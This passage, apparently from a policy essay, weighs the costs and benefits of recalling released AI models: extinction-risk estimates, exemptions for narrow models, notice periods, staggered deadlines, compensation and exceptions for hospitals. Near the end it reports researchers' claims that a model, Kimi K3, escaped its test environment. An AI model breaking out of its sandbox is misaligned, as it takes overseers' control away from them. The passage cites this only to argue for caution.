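The extinction column is even less reliable, because nobody can estimate a probability to within 1 in 420,000. The loss would be so large that almost any recall would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk at all. But a recall might raise the risk, for example by taking models away from safety researchers or from defenders against cyberattacks. An increase of 1 in 420,000 would count against a recall as heavily as a decrease of the same size would count for it. The cost of replacing models then hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether a recall would lower or raise the risk.

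Expert forecasts of extinction are also a poor measure of the risk from released models. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI advances at around 10 percent. Most of that risk presumably comes from systems that nobody has built yet, and recalling today's models would affect it only to the extent that people would have used them to build those systems.

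### Making a recall cheaper

Exempting narrow models would probably save the most money for the least loss of safety. MIRI's draft encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and would let the coalition's technical body authorise larger training runs for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In the earlier examples, exempting speech recognition would save the transcription service $243,000 and the pocket-translator maker up to $4.4 million.

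The exemption would have to depend on what a model can do, not on how a product uses it. A Qwen model that only writes summaries for a clinic keeps most of Qwen's other abilities, and anyone who copied the model file could use them. Some narrow models may also be dangerous. Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, works only with genetic sequences, but its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data as a precaution. A safe exemption would need separate rules for biological models.

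A long notice period makes replacing the model cheaper, but the danger continues until the recall takes effect. If the risk is spread evenly over three years, a year's notice gives up a third of the recall's benefit. Notice also gives people time to save copies, but they can do that in an afternoon, so a longer period probably leads to little extra copying.

A government could reduce the loss by setting different deadlines for different users. Under MIRI's plan for chips, monitoring would start on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100, with the smallest covered clusters following within two years. A recall could similarly require the largest hosting companies to stop running the model at once and give clinics and owners of offline devices a year or more. That would end most large-scale use early and leave the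 slow, expensive replacements until later.

Public compensation moves the cost from companies to taxpayers without reducing it much. Its main benefit is better compliance. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Compensation is easier to manage for chips than for weights, because an inspector can count chips. If the fund is too small, compensation can also delay the recall, as it did with Huawei equipment. A company that expects compensation also has less reason to avoid a risky model.

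A list of approved substitutes would save every company from testing the whole market itself. The government could test likely replacements before announcing the recall and negotiate licences for closed models that run offline. Companies would still have to check a substitute in their own product, but they could start from a short list, as Verint did. However, one mistaken approval could put the same flaw into thousands of products. Hosted substitutes are less risky here because the provider can correct or withdraw them.

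Exceptions for essential services would protect hospitals, emergency services and people who cannot speak clearly without a personalised model. Licensed laboratories would need a similar exception. If the main worry is criminal misuse, these exceptions would add little risk, because a criminal who can find an illegal copy doesn't need to steal one from a hospital.

Exempting hospitals and power stations from a recall would sacrifice much more safety if the worry is that the model itself will behave dangerously. MacCarthy mentions reports by cybersecurity researchers that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. A hospital or power station would be one of the worst places to leave a model that might do this. The exemption could therefore cover a model that drafts notes for a nurse to check, but not one that operates the hospital's computers.
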